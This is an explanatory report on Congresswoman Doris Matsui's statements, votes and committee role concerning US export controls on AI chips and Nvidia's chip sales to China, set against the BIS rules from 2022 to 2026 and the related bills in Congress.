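# Doris Matsui on AI chip export controls and chip sales to China

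## The chip rules and Matsui's role in Congress

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. The chips come mostly from Nvidia, an American company that designs them and has them made in Taiwan. The executive branch writes the detailed rules under a law that Congress passed in 2018 and can change. It has often tightened or loosened them, and members of Congress have had to respond as the rules changed.

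Doris Matsui, a Democrat, represents California's 7th district, which covers parts of Sacramento, El Dorado and San Joaquin counties. She entered the House in 2005, taking the seat her husband Bob Matsui had held until his death, and co-wrote the CHIPS for America Act, a 2020 bill to subsidise chip manufacturing in the United States. In November 2026 she won another term against a fellow Democrat, the Sacramento councilmember Mai Vang. *Matsui defeats Vang to hold Sacramento-area seat in Congress* (Leathley, 2026) put the margin at 53.3% to 46.7% with about 88% of votes counted. Matsui sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, according to Legisletter's *Doris Matsui*, on its subcommittees for energy and for communications and technology. She is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the communications subcommittee. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus,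 an informal group, lists her as one of its chairs. Democrats won both houses in the same election, so she will stop being ranking member when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Ranking members often become chairs when their party takes control, but the party chooses its chairs anew for each Congress.

### Which committees handle export controls

House rules explicitly assign export controls to the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senate rules assign them to the Banking Committee. A bill on chip sales to China normally goes to one of those committees first. Committee members question the officials who run the controls, and they cast the first recorded votes on changes to the controls.

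Energy and Commerce has a wide remit, which Legisletter lists as energy, healthcare, telecommunications, consumer protection, environmental quality, and interstate and foreign commerce. Chip exports fall outside it, despite the reference to foreign commerce, because they are specifically assigned to Foreign Affairs. Matsui's subcommittee deals day to day with telephone networks, broadcasting and the airwaves. The statements on the Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui's *Innovation and Technology* page reflect that focus, covering a television merger, the fund that subsidises phone and internet service, 911 systems, and whether Washington should override state AI laws.

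Matsui can still cosponsor an export-control bill, sign a letter or vote when a bill reaches the House floor, but she has to take a position far less often than members whose committees handle export controls. A thin record on the subject is roughly what her committee work would lead one to expect, so it is weak evidence about her views in either direction.

### Licences, thresholds and review policies

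The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It publishes technical descriptions of the goods it restricts. If a chip meets one of these descriptions and the buyer is in China, the seller must apply for a licence before shipping.

The review policy determines how officials decide on a licence application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application individually, usually against a set of conditions. A change of review policy can therefore turn a near-ban into a regulated trade without changing the licence requirement, which is roughly what happened to Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026.

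BIS can also restrict particular customers, whatever they are buying. Its Entity List names companies and institutions that need a licence for many American goods, and successive administrations have added Chinese firms to it.

For AI chips the main technical test is total processing performance (TPP). To find it, take the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the values being processed:

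TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The multiplication puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit operations gets the same score for both. Under the rule BIS issued in October 2023, a data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest controls. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area. It covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

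Two Nvidia products show how this works. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit under the 2023 limits, performs a reported 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

That is about half the 4,800 threshold and just under 2,400, where a lower tier of controls begins for chips above a certain density. The H20 is a version of the more powerful H100 with much of the silicon switched off, so its density is also low.

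The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. (Nvidia's data sheet advertises twice as many, on the assumption that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS does not count that shortcut.)

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

So the H200 scores 3.3 times the threshold and 6.7 times the H20.

Judged by TPP alone, the H20 could be sold to China, and until April 2025 the rules allowed it. But TPP measures only arithmetic, and a chip's usefulness also depends on how fast it can move data. When an AI model answers a question, a process known as inference, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the H20 as optimised for inference and memory bandwidth, and its memory is faster than that of the H100, the chip it derives from.

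In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed in communicating with other chips. Nvidia reported in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that officials cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials imposed the requirement by notifying the company directly and did not change the 4,800 threshold.

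### The rules of 2022 to 2024

BIS announced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, including Nvidia's two leading AI processors at the time, the A100 and H100, as well as chipmaking equipment. The 2022 test for whether a chip was controlled used both its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

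In October 2023, BIS closed that route by dropping link speed as a condition and relying on TPP and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. In November, Nvidia announced three more chips for China, including the H20.

In December 2024 BIS restricted additional chipmaking tools, as well as high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. It also added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List and extended American jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology, which affected South Korean firms operating in China. Nvidia could still sell the finished H20 chip, even though it contains high-bandwidth memory.

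### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners would have been exempt from licensing. Most other countries could have bought chips up to a cap on total computing power, with an easier path for data centers that BIS had approved in advance. The third tier, which included China, Russia and North Korea, faced a presumption that license applications would be denied. The rule also extended controls to the weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds) of the most advanced closed AI models.

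The rule was never put into practice. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text remained in the regulations for another year and a half. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

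### From the H20 to the H200

The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 effectively banned its sale to China for about three months. In July, Nvidia said the US government had assured it that licences would be granted. In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and of a comparable Advanced Micro Devices chip, the MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Chinese government then raised security concerns about the H20, according to the Congressional Research Service, so US approval alone did not reopen the market.

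On December 8, 2025, weeks after a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government would take a 25% share of the sales.

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a requirement that the computing power of a given product shipped to China not exceed half of what the seller had supplied to American customers.

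The government's 25% was an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), chips bound for China under the arrangement first enter the United States, where the tariff applies, and then go to the buyer.

### Subsidiaries and rented computing power

Two measures in 2026 dealt with Chinese companies that use American chips outside China. The first was BIS guidance of May 31 on Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries. As BIS described the controls later that year, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so supplying a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia requires one too.

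A Chinese company could still rent chips in a data center in a third country without importing or buying any. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It came into force on November 19, 2026. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules had "AI" because an executive order changed the government's terminology. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule. The rule appeared while investigators were looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

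The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the center will provide a significant amount of compute, or processing power, to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Morrison Foerster give the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, counted at one data center or across several that operate as a unit. Dividing by the H200's score gives a sense of the scale:

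12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

About 760 H200s are enough to reach the limit, which is a small installation by the standards of companies that train leading AI models.

The obligation still applies after the chips are first sold. A data center that bought its hardware to serve other customers needs a licence if it later begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Centers that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

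The same rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk that chips will be diverted to barred buyers. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made elsewhere. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

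### Where sales stand in December 2026

Under the January rule, licences came much faster than deliveries. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a growing group of licensed buyers and negligible shipments. The first chips arrived in August, after Beijing began granting import permission case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each licensed company was understood to have a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

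Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported at the end of August that Nvidia was still forecasting no revenue from data center sales in China. But in the quarter that ended on October 25, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

On November 17 Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China, had no current plans to resume and had left them out of its forecast. Given how August's forecast fared, the statement that shipments had ended matters more than the forecast of no sales. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

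The United States still allows H200 sales to China case by case, a policy that the November rule on data centers did not withdraw. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. For now, the tighter limit is China's own restrictions on imports, as Beijing tries to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because China had not yet let them in.

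## What Matsui has said about chips, AI and China

Matsui has spoken and written about chips since 2020, nearly always about making them in the United States. She has named China as a competitor in chipmaking several times. Searches found no statement of her position on export controls or on selling Nvidia's chips to China.

### The 2020 bill and the campaign to fund it

Matsui and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced the CHIPS for America Act in the House in June 2020, alongside Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner. Her office's *Matsui, McCaul, Warner, Cornyn, Kelly Call for Semiconductor Funding* (2022) says the bill aimed to increase federal incentives for advanced chip manufacturing, support research and make the supply chain more secure and transparent. Congress included an amendment based on the bill in the defence policy law for fiscal year 2021, which authorised the subsidies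 but did not fund them.

Export controls have a minor role in the enacted law. Section 9905 created a fund for semiconductor projects with allied governments, partly to harmonise the partners' export control policies. The provision does not restrict any sale, and many members contributed to the law, so it is weak evidence of Matsui's own view.

On April 13, 2021, Matsui and Michael McCaul led a bipartisan letter asking President Biden to support funding of at least the amounts in the original bill (date from McCaul's office, *McCaul and Matsui lead effort to urge Biden Administration to strengthen funding*, 2021). The letter's text, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Matsui Lead Effort to Urge Biden Administration to Strengthen Funding*, is the most direct about China of any Matsui statement found. The lawmakers wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was putting more than $150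 billion into chipmaking subsidies and $1.4 trillion into a wider drive for technological dominance, and that jobs and know-how lost to China would never come back. They also warned against depending on "a strategic competitor" for the chips that run the economy, the military and critical infrastructure.

They proposed that the United States and its allies "out-scale" China in advanced chipmaking. They did not ask Biden to restrict what China could buy. The letter came 18 months before BIS announced its first broad controls on AI chips, although the government was already restricting chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

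On March 8, 2022, Matsui, McCaul and three senators led 142 colleagues in writing to the party leaders of both chambers. The House and Senate had each passed a large competition bill, and the signers wanted the leaders to keep the full $52 billion for chips in the final version. They pointed out that the American share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%, and warned of falling further behind other countries, "most notably China". Again, they did not mention export controls.

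Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022. The act put $50 billion of its roughly $52 billion into a Commerce Department fund, with $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research.

### What subsidised companies may not do in China

For ten years, a company that takes the factory money may not make a significant deal that materially expands its chipmaking capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Commerce Department rules completed in September 2023 set the limit at 5% growth in a plant's capacity.

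The limits are looser for "legacy" chips, which for processors means 28-nanometre technology or older. An existing legacy plant in China can grow by up to 10%. A company can add more legacy capacity there if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in the local market. Recipients also may not do joint research with certain Chinese entities, or license technology to them, where the technology raises national security concerns. If a company breaks these terms, the Commerce Department can take back the whole award.

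Export controls apply to anyone who ships a controlled product, subsidised or not, while the conditions in the CHIPS and Science Act apply only to companies that accepted its subsidies and mainly concern where they build factories. Violators of export controls can face fines or prison.

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC illustrates the difference. It received the largest package of grants and loans, up to about $11.6 billion according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The conditions on that money restrict TSMC from expanding its plants in China, but it can still make H200s in Taiwan for Nvidia to sell in China. Nvidia is not on the list of recipients, so the conditions do not apply to it. A member of Congress could support these conditions and also favour selling AI chips to China without contradiction.

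### Military supply and chip design

On December 11, 2023, the Commerce Department signed its first preliminary agreement for a CHIPS Act award, with the defence contractor BAE Systems. Matsui and McCaul responded in *Matsui, McCaul Statement on First CHIPS Act Preliminary Memorandum of Terms* (2023), from Matsui's office. They said they had introduced the 2020 bill "to solve an urgent national security threat", because the military needs a secure and predictable supply of chips for its most sensitive equipment. They promised to keep working to carry out the law. They did not mention China or export controls, although BIS had tightened its AI chip rules less than two months earlier.

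Matsui marked the law's second anniversary with her office's *Matsui Statement on Two Year Anniversary of CHIPS and Science Act* (2024). She said the government had awarded over $30.5 billion for projects that it expected to create more than 115,000 jobs, and that private companies had announced nearly $450 billion of investment in chip manufacturing. This statement, too, was for the public and did not mention China or export controls.

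A week earlier Matsui had introduced the Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research (STAR) Act, a bipartisan bill to create a tax credit for spending on chip design. American companies already lead in design, whereas the 2022 subsidies went to manufacturing, where the country had fallen behind. A design credit suits a chip designer like Nvidia better than factory subsidies do. It would lower the cost of developing chips but does not address who may buy them.

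### The hearing of April 9, 2025

Matsui made her most extensive remarks on chips and AI at a hearing of the full Energy and Commerce Committee, and the U.S. Congress published the transcript. The witnesses included Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; Manish Bhatia, an executive at the memory chip maker Micron; and David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary. Just before Matsui's turn, a Republican member asked Schmidt about the risks from Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek. Schmidt recommended "more offense, not more defense", meaning heavy investment to stay ahead.

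Matsui began her five minutes by introducing herself as coauthor of the original CHIPS Act. She said the CHIPS and Science Act was working as intended, and that the government had used $50 billion "to spur a ninefold investment" of $450 billion by chip companies. But she said President Trump had threatened to abandon the effort, and his tariffs were raising the cost of aluminium, steel, semiconductors, electronics and other goods the country needs to compete in AI. She asked Schmidt and Bhatia how dismantling or delaying the law's programs would affect American competitiveness, especially in AI.

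Bhatia thanked Matsui for supporting the industry and described Micron's plan to invest more than $100 billion over 20 years. He welcomed an executive order from Trump that set up an office to speed up large projects, and did not join in her criticism of the administration. Matsui pressed him to confirm that he did not want any slowing down or pausing, and he agreed.

Schmidt backed her more fully. He said the United States had made a mistake 25 years earlier by getting out of chip manufacturing, and that getting back in would cost money. He described $10 billion of the $50 billion as research into new kinds of packaging, the technology for connecting chips to one another, and the other $40 billion as support for domestic production. He argued that national security justified the expense because the country should control its supply of the components that "do the thinking".

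On research, Matsui praised Schmidt's written testimony on cooperation between government, industry and universities, and contrasted it with the administration's record. She said that more than 75% of American researchers in one survey were considering leaving the country, and that Trump was firing experts and destroying the system of public research funding. She asked Turk whether this was consistent with strengthening American leadership in AI. He called it "absolutely inconsistent" and said the government was losing talent just when global competition made that talent most necessary.

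Her last question was about the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which supports technologies such as advanced nuclear power and long-duration energy storage. Turk said it was among the offices with the worst cuts. Time ran out before he finished, and Matsui said she would submit her other questions in writing.

Matsui did not mention China or export controls, though other members talked at length about competition with China. Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it that same day about the H20 licence requirement, so committee members probably did not yet know about it.

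### Tariffs and state AI laws

On May 7, 2025, when the H20 requirement was already public, Matsui and three other Democrats, Nanette Barragán, Jennifer McClellan and Greg Landsman, wrote to Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS. Their letter, released by Barragán's office (2025), was about imports. They asked the administration to drop its reported plans for tariffs on semiconductors and electronics.

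The lawmakers argued that the tariffs would raise prices and strain relations with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Malaysia. The tariffs could also make it more expensive to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in American telephone networks, a program within the remit of Matsui's subcommittee. The lawmakers called access to cutting-edge components essential to American leadership in AI, and said that disrupting it would slow the United States and give China an avoidable "strategic advantage".

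Of the statements found from Matsui, this one comes closest to the subject of access to compute. But the four were concerned with whether American companies could get the chips they needed. They did not discuss whether Chinese companies should get them or mention export controls.

At a hearing of her subcommittee on June 4, Matsui discussed a Republican proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Matsui (2025) accused the administration of "derailing our AI supply chain with tariffs", cutting research money and freezing broadband funds. She said the United States also had to lead in setting guardrails for AI because consumers would otherwise lose trust in it.

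The next day she and other California members sent Senate leaders a letter asking them to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Her office published the letter in *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The members disputed that state rules would make the country lose its lead in AI. They argued that sensible rules help companies innovate by building trust and fair competition. Matsui did not mention China or export controls on either occasion.

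### From chip supply to AI leadership

At the start of these five years, Matsui argued that the United States makes too small a share of the world's chips and relies on foreign factories for the rest. She considers this a security problem as well as an economic one because the military and critical infrastructure depend on chips. In 2025 she extended the argument to AI, saying that a country that wants to lead in AI needs a secure supply of chips, along with researchers, networks and rules that people trust.

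Matsui favours domestic manufacturing but opposes tariffs on foreign chips. These positions are compatible because American AI companies need imports from allies until large-scale production moves to the United States. In the May 2025 letter, she and her colleagues acknowledged that this could not happen quickly.

Matsui's support for American leadership does not show what she thinks China should be allowed to buy, because both sides of the debate over chip export controls say they want that leadership. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report on export controls, some people want to remove controls on advanced chips, partly so that Chinese companies depend more on American suppliers. Others respond that this would give China chips it lacks and reduce the United States' advantage.

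### The $450 billion claim

Matsui has used the $450 billion figure in two ways. In August 2024 she said that companies had *announced* nearly that much. By the April 2025 hearing, public money had *spurred* it:

$450 billion ÷ $50 billion = 9

The division is correct. But the later version treats announcements as investment and assumes that the law caused all of it.

An announced total can cover a long period, such as the 20 years of Micron's plan. Companies also change their schedules. The Congressional Research Service reports that Intel delayed the opening of its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030 and Micron moved its first New York plant from 2028 to 2030.

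The government had not spent its $50 billion either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of $31.2 billion in factory awards by April 2026. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the department generally pays after a company reaches an agreed milestone, so slow payment does not mean that nothing is happening. Companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, all by the contractual deadline. Intel's case is less reassuring, because in August 2025 the government dropped the company's remaining milestones in exchange for shares and counted all six of its projects as complete on the grounds that it had already spent enough money.

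The ninefold ratio also leaves out a large public cost. The 2022 law created a separate tax credit worth 25% of capital spending on chip plants and equipment, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. If the whole $450 billion qualified at the original rate, the credit would cost:

$450 billion × 25% = $112.5 billion

Some of the spending will not qualify, so this is an upper bound at that rate. Adding it to the $50 billion would lower the ratio from 9 to about 2.8.

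The law may not explain all of the new plants, since some companies announced theirs before it passed. GlobalFoundries committed to a second plant in Malta, New York, in July 2021, and Samsung announced its plant in Taylor, Texas, that November. Demand also matters. According to media reports, TSMC moved up mass production at its second Arizona plant from 2028 to 2027, and an executive credited customers' demand for AI.

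The best reply is that companies were already counting on subsidies. Congress had authorised them in the defence law, which took effect in January 2021, before either announcement. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of government money as early as June 2021. Local media reported that GlobalFoundries was waiting for Congress to act before submitting construction plans. TSMC said uncertainty about its award was one reason for an earlier delay in Arizona.

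This is decent evidence that subsidies affected when companies built plants, and probably whether they built some of them. It does not show how much of the $450 billion depended on the subsidies. The evidence supports Matsui's 2024 wording but not the stronger claim she made in 2025.

Her warning about dismantling the law's programs proved partly right. GAO found that the Commerce Department had cancelled research awards worth about $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress provided. The largest, $7.4 billion, was for running a national semiconductor research center. But the department added nine projects to the factory program between August 2025 and July 2026, and the Congressional Research Service had found no factory award that the government had publicly withdrawn or reduced.

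### Export controls and Nvidia

Web and news searches for Matsui's name with Nvidia, export controls and AI chips returned remarks by colleagues but none by her. One result was Fadel's (2026) interview, *Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove on efforts to restrict Chinese access to NVIDIA chips*, about attempts in Congress to question Lutnick on the subject. Kamlager-Dove's views are not evidence of Matsui's, though both are California Democrats.

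Coverage of an April 2026 hearing on chips also contains nothing from Matsui. Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* (2026) quotes three other Energy and Commerce Democrats who criticised the administration for undermining the CHIPS and Science Act. Matsui is not listed as a member of the commerce and manufacturing subcommittee, which held the hearing. The searches found little campaign coverage, and none of it mentioned chips. Associated Press' *Democrat Doris Matsui wins reelection to U.S. House* (2026) describes Mai Vang's case against her as a call for generational change.

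The searches did not cover every page of Matsui's website, Sacramento's local press coverage of chips, or the Congressional Record, which prints members' floor speeches. She may have addressed export controls in any of these, or in the written questions she promised at the April 2025 hearing. Members had ten business days to submit such questions, according to the printed volume from the U.S. Congress.

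## Her votes, bills and signatures on chip sales to China

Searches found one recorded vote by Matsui specifically on China's access to American AI chips. On January 12, 2026, she voted for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control the use of American chips over the internet. The cosponsor lists found for export-control bills do not include her, though some are incomplete. Most of the other bills have not moved past committees she does not sit on, so she has not had a chance to vote on them.

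### The Remote Access Security Act

The 2018 law behind the export controls covers sending goods abroad but does not explicitly cover using them from abroad. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) to add "remote access" to the law, meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection. Such use counts only if the Commerce Secretary determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

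The bill bans nothing by itself. In the House debate (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026), Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, gave the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center. Under the bill, Commerce could require a licence for that rental. The BIS rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals indirectly, by controlling the hardware in the data center.

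The House passed the bill 369 to 22, and the roll call in the Congressional Record (2026) lists Matsui among the yeas. House leaders brought it up under suspension of the rules, a procedure for bills with broad support that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. All 22 nays came from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026), so Matsui voted with every other Democrat who took part.

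Matsui's vote is good evidence that she was willing to give the government this power, but it does not show how she wants officials to use it. She did not speak in the debate, which lasted less than 14 minutes, and the bill's supporters had different reasons for backing it. Lawler spoke of closing a loophole that the Chinese Communist Party exploits. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that by passing the bill, members would tell President Trump to do more to protect American technology.

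The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in April 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In November, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) listed it among at least four chip bills that lawmakers were pressing colleagues to pass. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will expire.

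### Chip smuggling

Chip smugglers use false papers, middlemen and front companies to get controlled chips to barred buyers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range that shows how little outsiders know about the size of the trade. Representatives Gabe Amo and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the estimate in a January 2026 letter (Office of Rep. Gabe Amo, 2026).

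On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network dealing in at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Trump approved H200 sales to China the same day. In March 2026 the department unsealed an indictment alleging that smugglers had diverted servers worth more than $2.5 billion to Chinese customers. *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), by FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, describes the case and cites a February Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled chips from Blackwell, a newer Nvidia generation than the H200.

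The subject became far more prominent in November 2026, when Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. Reuters had reported that US authorities suspect Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, the Nvidia partner under investigation over diverted chips, of spying for China. Jensen Huang left after reports of a romantic relationship between the two. Beijing denies that Alice Huang is a spy.

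Craig Singleton and Ryan Fedasiuk, the analysts who briefed FDD Action, argue that smuggling is a sign that the controls work, because buyers who could purchase chips openly would not need a black market. Smuggling is a sign that Chinese buyers want chips they cannot buy legally. But estimates of how many chips get through are too imprecise to show whether the controls keep much computing power out of China.

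### The Chip Security Act and location verification

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The bill would require controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported, starting within 180 days of enactment. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and end user, and would have a year to study further safeguards.

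One proposed method of verification relies on timing. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

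The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. Delays can only make a chip look farther away, so a smuggler could not use them to pass off a chip in Shenzhen as one in Texas. But extracting the secret key would defeat the check. The check also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not catch a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia.

The chip industry's main objection is that foreign customers would lose trust in its products. In September 2026, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the Senate version out of the annual defence bill. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes their warning that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology does harm. The groups argue that foreign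 customers will distrust American products if they think Washington can track their hardware. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying.

This objection has some merit, since the Chinese government raised security concerns about the H20 in 2025. But no such law was in force then, so rejecting the bill would not remove the suspicion. Foreign buyers who want the fastest chips also have few alternatives.

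The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. Matsui is not on the committee, so she had no vote. PolicyRisk lists no roll call in the full House. As of September 2026, it lists 36 cosponsors, and Matsui is not one of them. Fourteen of the House's more than 200 Democrats are cosponsors. One of them, Greg Landsman, signed the May 2025 letter on chip tariffs with Matsui and cosponsored the bill in December 2025.

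Members often back bills they have not cosponsored, so declining to cosponsor this one does not mean opposition. More than nine in ten House Democrats did not cosponsor it, yet no one on the committee voted against it. Members tend to sign on when a colleague asks or when the subject falls within their committee work.

### Four bills without a House vote

Searches found no vote by the full House on any of the other main proposals on chip sales, and therefore no floor vote by Matsui on them.

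The GAIN AI Act would require a company seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to a country of concern to offer them to American buyers first, with at least 15 business days of public notice, according to ExecutiveGov. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House China committee, introduced the House bill on October 30, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025). Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence law. Searches did not turn up a full list of cosponsors.

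The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would let Congress review advanced chip sales to adversaries, much as it has reviewed arms sales since 1976. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs Foreign Affairs, introduced it ten days after Trump approved H200 sales. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the committee advanced it in January 2026 over the opposition of David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. FastDemocracy's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists McCaul and Meeks among the cosponsors. Matsui was not among the names found, but that list too was incomplete.

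The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) would press allied governments to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and, if they refused, extend US controls to their companies' sales. One target is the servicing of lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) that the Dutch company ASML has already sold to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, 2026. It has 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors, according to FYI's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Matsui was not among the original cosponsors listed in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office.

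Ami Bera, a Democrat from the district next to Matsui's, proposed the strictest check on sales. The Office of Rep. Ami Bera's *Rep. Bera Introduces Legislation to Require Congressional Approval* explains that no advanced AI chip could go to China unless both the executive branch and Congress approved. The bill covers chips with a TPP above 2,400, a performance density of at least 1.6, or fast enough memory or links to other chips. The H200 is far above the first limit. The H20, at 2,368, is just below it, but dividing by the 814 square millimetres of the H100 die it derives from gives:

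2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 exceeds the density limit, so the bill would cover it as well. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the China committee, introduced the bill with Bera. Searches found no committee vote on it and no list of other cosponsors.

### Chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so it is a convenient place to attach measures that might not pass alone. Roll Call reported in September 2026 that Senate Republicans had agreed to put the Senate's chip-tracking bill and the Senate counterpart to the MATCH Act into a large amendment. By late November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described Republican support for tighter controls as possibly enough to override a veto. Congress was still weighing the measures on December 3, according to The Washington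 Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

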